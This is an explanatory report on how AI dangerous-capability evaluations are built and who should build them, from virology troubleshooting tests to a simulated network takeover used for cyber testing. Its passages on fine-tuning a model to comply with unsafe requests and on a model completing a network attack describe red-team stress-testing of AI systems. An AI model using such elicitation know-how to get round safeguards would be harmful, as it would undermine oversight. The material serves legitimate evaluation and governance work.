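# Who should build AI model evaluations: governments, contractors, grant-funded third parties or AI companies

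## What does building an AI evaluation involve, and what are the four ways to organise it?

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards keep it from doing. The simplest kind consists of a few hundred written questions, a marking guide, and software that asks the model the questions and records its answers. Other kinds have the model work through a long computer task on its own, or compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. AI companies, which train and sell the models, use the results when deciding whether a model is ready for release. Governments use them to learn what a new model might let people do in areas such as biology or computer hacking.

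The builder of an AI evaluation chooses a danger to test for, writes the tasks, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and sets what counts as a worrying score. These choices largely determine the result. For example, the same model could look dangerous when the questions are easy but harmless when the prompt is carelessly written.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in January 2025, sets out four arrangements for building an AI evaluation: a government body builds it, a government builds it together with contractors, third parties build it on grants, or AI companies build it themselves. The four differ mostly in who holds the skills, information, model access and money that each step requires.

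A test of whether a model can troubleshoot virology laboratory work illustrates the steps in building an evaluation. In the scenario being tested, a scientist follows a protocol, the experiment fails, and she describes the failure to the model and asks what went wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) for this purpose. OpenAI built another test, TroubleshootingBench, which covers virology among other fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report for two models that anyone can download, explains how the company built TroubleshootingBench.

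### From a danger to a set of questions

The builder starts with a risk model, an account of how some ability in an AI model could lead to harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that without one, nobody can turn a score into a judgment about risk. In virology, the risk model is roughly that experiments often fail, and the knowledge of how to rescue them is held largely by people who have done it, so someone with no experienced colleague to ask gets stuck. An AI model that could stand in for that colleague would remove the obstacle for a graduate student, but also for someone who wanted to cause harm.

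Writing this down takes people who know both laboratory practice and biosecurity. In the AI Security Institute's experience, detailed risk modelling also often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overrating that need, and give troubleshooting as an example of what a builder can test without a security clearance. At this stage, nobody needs access to a model, and the cost is a few specialists' salaries.

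Next the builder turns the risk into a question with a measurable answer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testing bodies, calls what is being measured the "measurement construct" and asks for a precise definition, including what it leaves out. For the virology test, the question might be whether a model, given a protocol with one mistake and a description of the failed result, finds the fix as often as a practising scientist does. This leaves out obtaining materials and doing hands-on work. The builder should also decide which score would count as alarming before the results arrive, because afterwards there will be pressure to choose a convenient one. This step costs very little, but it needs someone trained in measurement as well as a biologist, because a mistake here undermines all the later work.

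The next step is writing the tasks, which is the first major expense. OpenAI asked scientists with relevant PhDs to write out protocols they had personally used in the lab. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change at least several steps, so that a model could not recall the original. The scientists then wrote three questions for each protocol, each of which introduced a subtle, realistic error and described what went wrong as a result. They submitted more than 100 protocols, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and OpenAI kept 52. It discarded about half of them, which matters when budgeting for such a test.

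Some prices for similar work are public. *LabCompiler* (2026), which includes a test on errors in laboratory protocols, reports paying experts 5 dollars for each item they reviewed and 10 dollars for each curated item that survived. At those rates, several hundred items cost a few thousand dollars, which looks low for PhD-level labour and excludes the cost of the staff who manage it. *LABBench2* (2026), a broader biology test, reports contracting experts who held or were finishing PhDs and building a web platform where they could write and revise questions. None of this requires classified information or special access to a model, though builders usually want to try the questions on a model to check that they aren't trivial.

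### Getting the model to do its best

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also mean that the model refused, misread the format, or needed a better prompt. Elicitation is the effort to rule out these other explanations through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Machine-learning engineers take over from the biologists at this step.

Model access also starts to matter here. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access a tester can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is unrestricted and includes the ability to train the model further.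 Access to the internals also gives outsiders more chances to leak trade secrets or steal the model, which is the reason companies usually give for withholding it. Most third-party testers today get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

Black-box access may be enough for the virology test, unless the only version available refuses questions about viruses. In that case, the test measures refusals rather than knowledge of virology. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI went further with its own model, gpt-oss-120b. It trained the model to comply with unsafe requests and browse the web, then trained it on expert data relevant to biological risk, to find out what a capable adversary could get from the downloadable weights. An outsider with enough money and engineers can attempt this with an open model, but needs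 the company's permission to do it with a closed one.

The AI Security Institute wants a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model. It also wants regular technical discussions with the company staff who have the most experience of evaluating it. Company staff know what makes a particular model perform well, and expertise in a subject such as virology is no substitute for that knowledge.

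Elicitation can also be overdone. If an engineer keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, that score won't show how well the model does on new questions. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and holding back 20 to 30% for the reported result. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, so the rule would leave only 31 to 47 for the score, which is a small sample. Careful elicitation therefore requires more questions, which raises the cost of building the evaluation.

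The supporting software now adds little to the cost of an evaluation. The UK institute's free framework, Inspect, queries models, runs tools and logs results, so builders who use it have far less code to write. They still have to do the work specific to each test. For example, OpenAI let its models browse the web during some of the biology tests, so it had to block sites, run a classifier over the transcripts to flag cheating and have people read what was flagged.

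### Marking, comparing, checking

The VCT avoids most of the scoring problem because each question asks the model to pick out every true statement from a list, so a program can mark the answers. However, a nearly right answer scores the same as a completely wrong one unless someone adds a second measure for partial credit. Open-ended questions are closer to what a scientist would ask, but they are much harder to mark.

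Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe how the UK institute handles open-ended questions. Experts write guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or wrong. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the builders revise the questions and guidance together, usually two or three times. A language model marks most of the answers, because having experts mark them all would be too slow and expensive. When a much stronger or unfamiliar system appears, experts typically mark 50 answers by hand, and the institute compares their marks with the language model's. On finished question sets, agreement is typically between 0.75 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This check requires more computing time and work from subject experts each time the models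 improve.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had 12 PhD experts answer one question from each protocol and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. Every model it tested scored below that. Baselines like this are expensive because experts have to work through each problem from scratch. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports expert baselines with 15 to 30 minutes per question. At that pace, 12 people answering 52 questions each would need about 150 to 310 hours in total.

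Human baselines are also hard to measure and to compare between reports. The UK institute tried paying people a base rate per answer with a bonus for correct ones, and found that some of them typed a short wrong answer to hard questions and moved on. OpenAI gives 40% as the average human score on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, while Zhang and colleagues give 22.2% for experts on the VCT, but the question sets differ and the scoring may too. A model that scored 30% would be below one baseline and above the other, and someone writing a press release could choose which to cite.

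Validation means checking whether the test measures what its builder claims. Part of this work is having specialists check the questions. *VIALS* (2026), a test on reading laboratory images, had a second and often a third expert answer each question without seeing the official answer, and dropped questions on which the experts could not agree. Each attempt took 16 minutes on average, so two attempts on each of 156 questions would take about 83 hours. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) had at least two PhD scientists review each task and kept 149 tasks.

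It is harder to establish whether a high score predicts what someone can do in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this with a human uplift study, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. Novices scored 5.1% on the VCT with ordinary internet access and 27.7% with help from language models, which is above the expert score. But the group that did the written tasks had only ten people, and they were still answering questions on a screen. Whether such scores carry over to physical lab work remains understudied, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), and most earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or ran only briefly. An evaluation builder who wants to test this needs a laboratory, volunteers, ethics approval and a much larger budget. Without further evidence, a virology test made up only of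 questions can support a claim about the advice a model gives, but not a claim about weapons.

### Writing it up and keeping it alive

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological test should disclose, including the number of questions, how the builder made the marking guide and how the human comparison group was recruited. Where details would help someone trying to cause harm, they propose that an independent body review the full report and vouch for it in the published version. Documentation takes little besides staff time, but only the builder can supply much of it.

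The UK institute writes most of the report before it gets access to the model. Its staff settle the method, the scoring and the form of the results in advance, leaving only the final prompts and settings for later.

An evaluation needs upkeep for as long as it is used, because questions leak into training data and models become too capable for them. The AI Security Institute keeps a private set of biology questions on which experts average 38%. A model first beat biology PhD holders on it in 2024, and the best models now score far higher than they do, so the set can no longer show how far a new model exceeds an expert in ways that matter for risk. The institute also observes that people become less likely to examine a test's questions closely once the test is popular. The number of questions in a test can also change. OpenAI's model card mentions 350 virology troubleshooting questions from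 SecureBio and, separately, a final VCT set of 322, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the full VCT as 279. Without version labels, two scores on "the virology test" may not be comparable. Upkeep takes money every year, which is awkward for funders who expect to pay for an evaluation only once.

### Building, running and interpreting

In principle, building an evaluation produces a test that someone else can use. Running it means applying the test to a particular model and recording what happens. Interpreting it means deciding what the results imply about risk.

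Different organisations often do these jobs. For example, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the VCT, and a company ran it on its own model and included the results in its safety report, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Official guidance mostly concerns the later stages. NAAIMES puts both building and interpretation outside its scope. The US draft guidance, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces, begins with choosing a benchmark, then covers running it and reporting the results. Both start from an existing test. Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction between generating facts about a model and analysing the evidence, and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills look so different.

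In practice, building an evaluation overlaps with running it, most of all at elicitation, where prompts and tools are tuned to get the best performance from a model. A builder can write virology questions without access to the model that will answer them, but tuning prompts and tools to a model takes trial and error on that model. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that building this part of an evaluation can take the same access as running it. An outside builder with no access before release can therefore finish most of the test and still lack the elicitation needed to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor prompts and tools.

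Whoever runs a test can also change it without readers noticing. The makers of the Beam model dropped the 172 VCT questions that need images, and they warn readers not to treat the score as a result on the whole test. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a protocol test by the research organisation FutureHouse, and made them open-ended, which increased their difficulty. There were decent reasons for both changes, but the resulting tests differ from what the original builders designed, and readers need to know what changed to interpret the scores correctly.

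### The four approaches

In the memo's first approach, an AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, controls the work from start to finish. It may consult other government experts. Thurnherr and colleagues credit this approach with information security, independence from the companies and access to classified material, but say it demands a lot of public resources and does nothing to help other builders get started.

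A government can instead hire outside organisations or individuals to build evaluations jointly with its own staff. This brings in specialised expertise while keeping oversight fairly easy and allowing the use of classified material. It also takes a lot of resources, plus the work of coordinating everyone involved.

Grants differ in that the recipient builds the evaluation independently. The memo favours this approach because it brings new builders into the field, lets several groups replicate work and leaves room to experiment. It concedes that quality control is weaker and public accountability lower. Its grant category also includes money from AI companies, which deserves more attention than the memo's table gives it. The table puts a university group on a government grant in the same row, with the same advantages, as that group on a grant from the company whose model it will test, although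 the two cases clearly differ in independence.

Finally, AI companies can build evaluations themselves, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The memo lists high expertise and cost-effectiveness as advantages. The disadvantages are a conflict of interest, since the company gains from a reassuring result, and, again, less quality control and oversight.

The memo gives no figures for any of this. It grew out of a workshop, and its authors include staff of SecureBio, the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK institute, so some of them were describing their own work. The memo offers informed judgment that is useful for sorting cases and for the criteria it later proposes for choosing among them, but its claims about cost in particular need checking against real projects.

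When a vendor helps build an evaluation, the category depends on who commissions the work and has the final say on the design. OpenAI designed its long-form questions on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. These questions count as company-built because OpenAI commissioned the work for its own assessment. If a government had hired the firm to write the same questions, they would count as contractor-built. With a true grant, the recipient has the final say on the design. Running someone else's evaluation doesn't change its category, so the VCT remains a third-party evaluation when OpenAI uses it.

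### Four yardsticks

One criterion for judging builders is capability, meaning whether they have the skill, information (classified or commercial) and model access the work requires. A builder can have one of these and lack the others. For example, a group of virologists may write excellent questions but have no way to get answers that reflect the model's full ability.

Cost means the whole bill, including expert time, engineers, computing, coordination and the yearly upkeep, whoever pays it.

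Legitimacy has two parts, independence and public accountability. A builder is independent if it has nothing to gain from one result over another. It is publicly accountable if someone answerable to the public can inspect its work and demand changes. A builder can have one without the other. A nonprofit funded by private donations, for example, may be entirely independent of the AI companies but not accountable to voters.

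Speed is the time from spotting a risk to having a test ready for use. It matters because evaluators can have very little time to run a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The UK institute estimates that its automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Evaluators can't recruit a dozen virologists in that time, so they need to have the questions, the marking guide and the human baseline ready before they receive the model.

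## Who builds the evaluations that AI companies report today?

AI companies do most of the evaluations in their own reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 75 public system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. It links each evaluation cited in them to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The average system card had about seven evaluations, about two of which came from outside the company.

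A small group of organisations produces the external evaluations, and the same ones appear in different companies' system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, which often focus on particular risks, and the UK and US testing bodies as examples of government evaluators. Only a few AI companies take part in outside assessment, and they do so voluntarily.

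### Internal evaluations with outside parts

The 68% figure describes evaluators, who don't always build the evaluations they run. When a company runs the Virology Capabilities Test on its own model, for example, the evaluation is internal if classified by who ran it, even though people outside the company built the test.

Companies also report some evaluations that outside organizations built or helped build. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, lists a set of long virology tasks among Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic built these tasks with SecureBio. An earlier edition, from July 2025, describes how one company tested whether its model could do AI research. The company used the harder part of SWE-bench Verified (a public coding test), a METR task on removing duplicates from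 data, two suites of its own, and a survey about use of the model inside the company. If the company ran all five, they would all count as internal by who ran them, but the company built only the two suites and the survey.

So 68% is probably too high an estimate of the share of evaluations that AI companies build. It could also be too low, because an outside evaluator can run a test that a company wrote, but in the examples here companies run tests that others wrote.

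The figure also gives every evaluation equal weight, so a set of 50 multiple-choice questions counts as much as a laboratory trial that lasts for months. If a company ran nine short question sets and then let an outside group spend weeks trying to get the model to carry out a cyberattack, its system card would be 90% internal, even if the outside group's result decided the release. The total also depends on how one divides the tests. One of the two AI research suites in the July list contains six tasks, which could reasonably count as one evaluation or as six.

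The 68% figure leaves out unpublished evaluations. Companies choose what goes into a system card and probably run many tests that never appear in one. Outside evaluators may also do confidential work. Counting unpublished internal tests would raise the internal share above 68%, while counting unpublished external ones would lower it. It's hard to correct the figure without knowing how many there are of each.

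### Who pays the outside evaluators

Funding for outside evaluators comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that evaluators share funders significantly more than they would if funders were assigned at random.

This is a fairly low bar, because funders don't pick evaluators at random. A foundation that worries about AI-assisted bioweapons will support several of the few groups that work on that risk. Any small field would probably show some clustering for the same reason. The finding matters more because, if one large funder changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose income at the same time, and several companies would lose the outside tests in their system cards.

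Some evaluators receive money from AI companies whose models they help to evaluate. This overlap is fairly common in AI research, though it may or may not affect the results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed evaluations of models from many developers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Its acknowledgements list those three companies among the supporters of one of the paper's advisers, along with US government agencies and philanthropic funders. A map of funding based on such disclosures will miss any undisclosed funding, so the real network could be more or less concentrated than it appears.

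### What companies cover and what they leave to others

System cards also omit much outside work. University researchers often test a model after its release, and the company has no obligation to mention what they find. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that model makers published at release and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Companies made about five in six of the models, and universities, nonprofits and government laboratories made the rest.

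The study covers seven social impacts of AI and leaves out subjects such as biosecurity, so it excludes the joint reports that companies produced with the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research. It provides little evidence on the dangerous-capability tests that take up much of the debate over who should build evaluations. But it shows how work divides between companies and outsiders when outsiders don't need special permission to start.

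| Topic | Share of release reports that mention it | Third-party entries in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

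Each entry in the table's last column is one model's result from one source, so a paper that tests ten models can supply ten entries.

Sensitive content gets the most attention from both sides. Employees of model makers told the researchers that companies worry hateful output will damage their reputation, and that sensitive content is easier to measure than most of the other topics. Even so, half of the release reports don't mention it. About a fifth of the 54 model makers, including xAI and Tencent, reported nothing on any of the seven topics when they released their models.

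The last row of the table shows a limit on what outsiders can evaluate. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the company knows whom it hired to label the data, where they live and what it paid them. Environmental costs are similar. Outsiders can estimate them if they know how much computing a model used, but one interviewee said that some computing providers won't even give the zip code of a data centre, which outsiders need in order to calculate the emissions from its electricity. These rows are more about how a company makes and runs a model than about what the model does. If the company won't release the information, giving an outside evaluation builder more money or better engineers won't help much.

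Reuel and colleagues also graded how much detail each source gave, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. These averages understate how much detail companies give on the topics they cover, because a release report gets a zero for every topic it skips, whereas a university group that studies only bias gets no zeros for ignoring carbon emissions. Without the skipped topics, the study's figures imply an average of about 1.7 for the release reports, which narrows the third parties' lead from nearly two points to about one. A typical company report that does cover a topic therefore gives a result but doesn't explain enough about how the company got it.

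The grades measure only how well a report describes an evaluation, so a careful account of a badly designed bias test could get a 3.

Third parties mostly test models from the United States, followed by Chinese ones, probably because people use those most. A less popular model may get no outside evaluation, leaving only its maker's report.

### Reporting that has declined

Companies used to disclose more about environmental impact in their release reports. The reports averaged 2.0 and 2.25 out of 3 on this topic in the second and third quarters of 2022, but no more than 0.27 in any of the first three quarters of 2025. The 2022 averages cover only nine models, so a few thorough reports could have raised them. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive releases from the same company, so new companies entering the sample are unlikely to be the only cause.

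One company interviewee called the environment a touchy subject and said that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Companies have published environmental figures before, so technical difficulty can't fully explain why the figures are missing now.

The trend for bias is less clear. Meta reported in detail on bias in its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned it only vaguely in the most recent release the study covers, and the researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all the model makers, the average for bias reporting fell from about 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the data. That quarter includes only 11 models, so it's too early to call the rise a recovery, but it weakens the case for a steady decline. An interviewee at one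 company said that staff considered bias to a reasonable extent but played it down because of the political climate. If that is common, companies may have run some bias tests that they chose not to report.

These explanations come from ten interviews in September 2025, mostly with people in Europe and North America. They help explain why a company might stop reporting something, but they can't establish how many companies stopped for these reasons.

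### What reports disclose about the evaluator

To judge an evaluation, a reader needs to know who did it, what access they had and who paid them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked how often reports include this information. The first version of their paper covers 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Thirteen came from AI companies and seven from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes.

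Most of the reports explained what the evaluators tested and at least outlined how. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their track record. Seven specified the resources available to the evaluators, including the type of model access, computing power and time. Four said whether they had gone through peer review or another quality check before publication. None stated when its results would go out of date, for example after further training of the model.

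When a report doesn't describe the evaluator's access to the model, a low score is hard to interpret. The evaluator may have had too little time with the model, or only a version that refuses to answer.

Disclosure was weakest on independence. Only three of the 20 reports gave any details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those details were mostly about the people who provided human baselines, with little about the evaluation team. One of the three reports came from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero on this point, although independence is one of the main reasons for using an outside evaluator.

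Outside evaluators' reports scored only a little higher overall, averaging about 1.0 on the study's scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.8 for the companies' reports. A Google report on Gemini 1.5 scored highest, and reports from Mistral and DeepSeek scored lowest. The study covered so few reports that one or two more could change the gap, and practice may have improved since early 2025. The scores also reflect only what the reports disclosed, so an evaluator with excellent safeguards against conflicts of interest would get a zero if its report didn't mention them.

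One person who works on evaluation reports told Staufer and colleagues that writers often leave out details about evaluators because they are short of time or think the technical description is enough to show quality. People in the field currently judge evaluators mostly by reputation. That may work while evaluators are few and well known, but it is of little use to a policymaker reading a system card for the first time.

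## What does a government gain and lose by building evaluations itself?

A government can pay for evaluations out of taxes, so the people who build them need no money from AI companies. They can also use classified intelligence about who might misuse a model. But they depend on the companies for access to models before release, and they answer to politicians, who may prefer one result over another.

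The UK's AI Security Institute builds its own evaluations. So does its American counterpart, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American body opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

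### Staff, models and secure rooms

A public body first has to hire people who understand advanced models, and many of those people have worked for AI companies. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This experience helps with elicitation, but it also means some public evaluators are testing their former employers' models.

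New public bodies can lose their staff quickly. On the first day of President Trump's second term, the White House personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, mostly recent hires with less job protection. Virtually everyone at the US institute was probationary, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay that argues for keeping it. The administration later clarified that it wasn't ordering agencies to fire anyone, and the institute survived.

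CAISI also has agreements with AI companies that let government staff evaluate models before and after release. Companies frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

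The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A tester who puts secret information about a hostile state's methods into a prompt has to know that the prompt won't end up on a company's ordinary servers. Few outside evaluation builders have classified facilities or staff cleared to use them.

### What only a government can build

The AI Security Institute argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. Partly for that reason, it favoured topics where government has special expertise and where it wouldn't duplicate other people's work.

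Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a group tried to make a biological weapon and failed at a particular step. A test of whether a model could get the group past that step would be more useful than a general virology test, but nobody outside government could write it or would know that it was needed.

This argument applies to fewer evaluations than it seems to, though. As Thurnherr and colleagues caution, much biological work needs no clearance, and both the Virology Capabilities Test and TroubleshootingBench came from outside government. In computer security, the research organisation RAND ran its own offensive tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that simple hacking puzzles may be nearly useless for telling the best models apart, which agrees with the UK institute's findings.

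Secret information matters most when the builder chooses which danger to test for and when someone later decides which score is alarming. Most of the work comes between these steps. If a government classifies the whole job because part of it is sensitive, it excludes most of the people who could do the rest.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known evaluation is a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. The institute has tested hacking ability since 2023, at first by asking chatbots questions and then with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at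 73% of its attempts on them.

Each of those challenges tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that starts with looking around the network and ends with full control of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out getting in. Evaluators count how many steps the model completes, which gives them a useful score even when it doesn't finish.

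In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete the institute's other network simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

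The institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access. A full takeover of "The Last Ones" doesn't show that a model could do the same to a bank, because nobody is defending the simulated network, it lacks the defensive software that companies often use, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The test may also understate what the model can do, since each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably get further.

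The work shows that a public body can build a technically demanding evaluation that distinguishes between the best models, but not that a company or specialist firm would have done worse with the same money.

### Tools and platforms for other builders

The UK institute wrote Inspect, its free testing software, for its own tests and for everyone else's. Inspect handles long conversations, marking by a language model, and the scaffolds (supporting software) that let a model use tools and work through a task in stages. It is a good counterexample to the memo's claim that in-house government work does nothing for other evaluation builders. A firm that sells evaluations would have less reason to give such software away.

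NIST is also building a shared platform, run by a different division from CAISI. NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, in July with three tests and results from one model. Outside groups give NIST a private dataset and a task. Other participants submit models, and NIST tests them in an environment where their developers can't see the data and so can't train on the answers. The first three tasks cover genomics, events in video, and images from research on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures).

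Over four phases, NIST hopes to expand AITE to hundreds of datasets and tasks and to automate it fully. It has given no dates for the phases, which depend on its capacity and how many people take part. It plans a public leaderboard that shows each model's score, the metric and the uncertainty. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the few current tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

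None of the first tasks concerns weapons or hacking, so AITE can't yet replace any evaluations of the risks that worry governments most. The way it divides the work is more interesting. The data providers contribute specialist knowledge that NIST would otherwise have to hire people for, and NIST contributes the metrics, the scoring and a neutral place to run the test.

### What it costs

The UK spends far more on its government AI institute than the United States does. Research plans from DSIT, the UK science ministry, give the AI Security Institute £66 million, followed by £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million, which matches £60 million at $1.33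 to the pound.

The UK figure falls by 9% after the first year and then stays flat, so inflation will reduce what it buys. Over the same period, the institute will have to build longer and harder tests to keep up with the models. However, it has priority access to public computing, which its budget may not fully reflect.

Neither budget shows what it costs to build an evaluation, because both also cover running tests and other work. CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations doesn't help, because it counts assessments of models, and many assessments can use the same set of questions. The budgets are better evidence of the least a government must spend to have a team at all. On $10 million a year, CAISI still got early access to models from the leading companies, and OpenAI praised its testing.

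### The American centre and the White House

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name near the start of Trump's second term, and the institute's priorities changed too. The tasks listed in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) include building and maintaining evaluations related to national security, testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk.

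In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times. His replacement left after a few months. In May the White House had CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

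In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI had been urging the administration to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

By October the centre had its third name, and the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story in The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, when the centre still had no permanent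 director, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues that officials should explain decisions like these in public. Others think that CAISI, a small and neglected office, could gain influence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. That is plausible, since it has little of either now.

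Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, and none of them claims that anyone changed a result. But outsiders would now find it hard to tell if someone had, because they no longer see the results. The halt in publication is therefore more worrying than the new reporting line.

The British case supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 a minister said that the AI Security Institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has changed its name for political reasons too. The science secretary told Parliament in a letter that "security" better reflects the institute's focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). Yet the institute was still publishing results from its simulated networks in July 2026, so readers can compare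 its findings with ministers' statements.

Independence and public accountability can conflict when a government builds evaluations itself. A minister who can order the builder to fix a bad test can also order it to drop an embarrassing one. Voters may want their government to choose which dangers to test for first, but a new government could then end work on tests for bias or misinformation after the next election.

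A government may also benefit from a particular evaluation result. The US government wants American companies to lead in AI, and a June 2026 memorandum from the president directs security agencies to give their staff wide access to the most advanced models. An administration in a dispute with one company might welcome a bad score for that company. These are conflicts of interest, though they differ from a company's interest in selling its own model and may cancel out in some cases.

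### A secret test with a secret threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which preceded the halt in publication, on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

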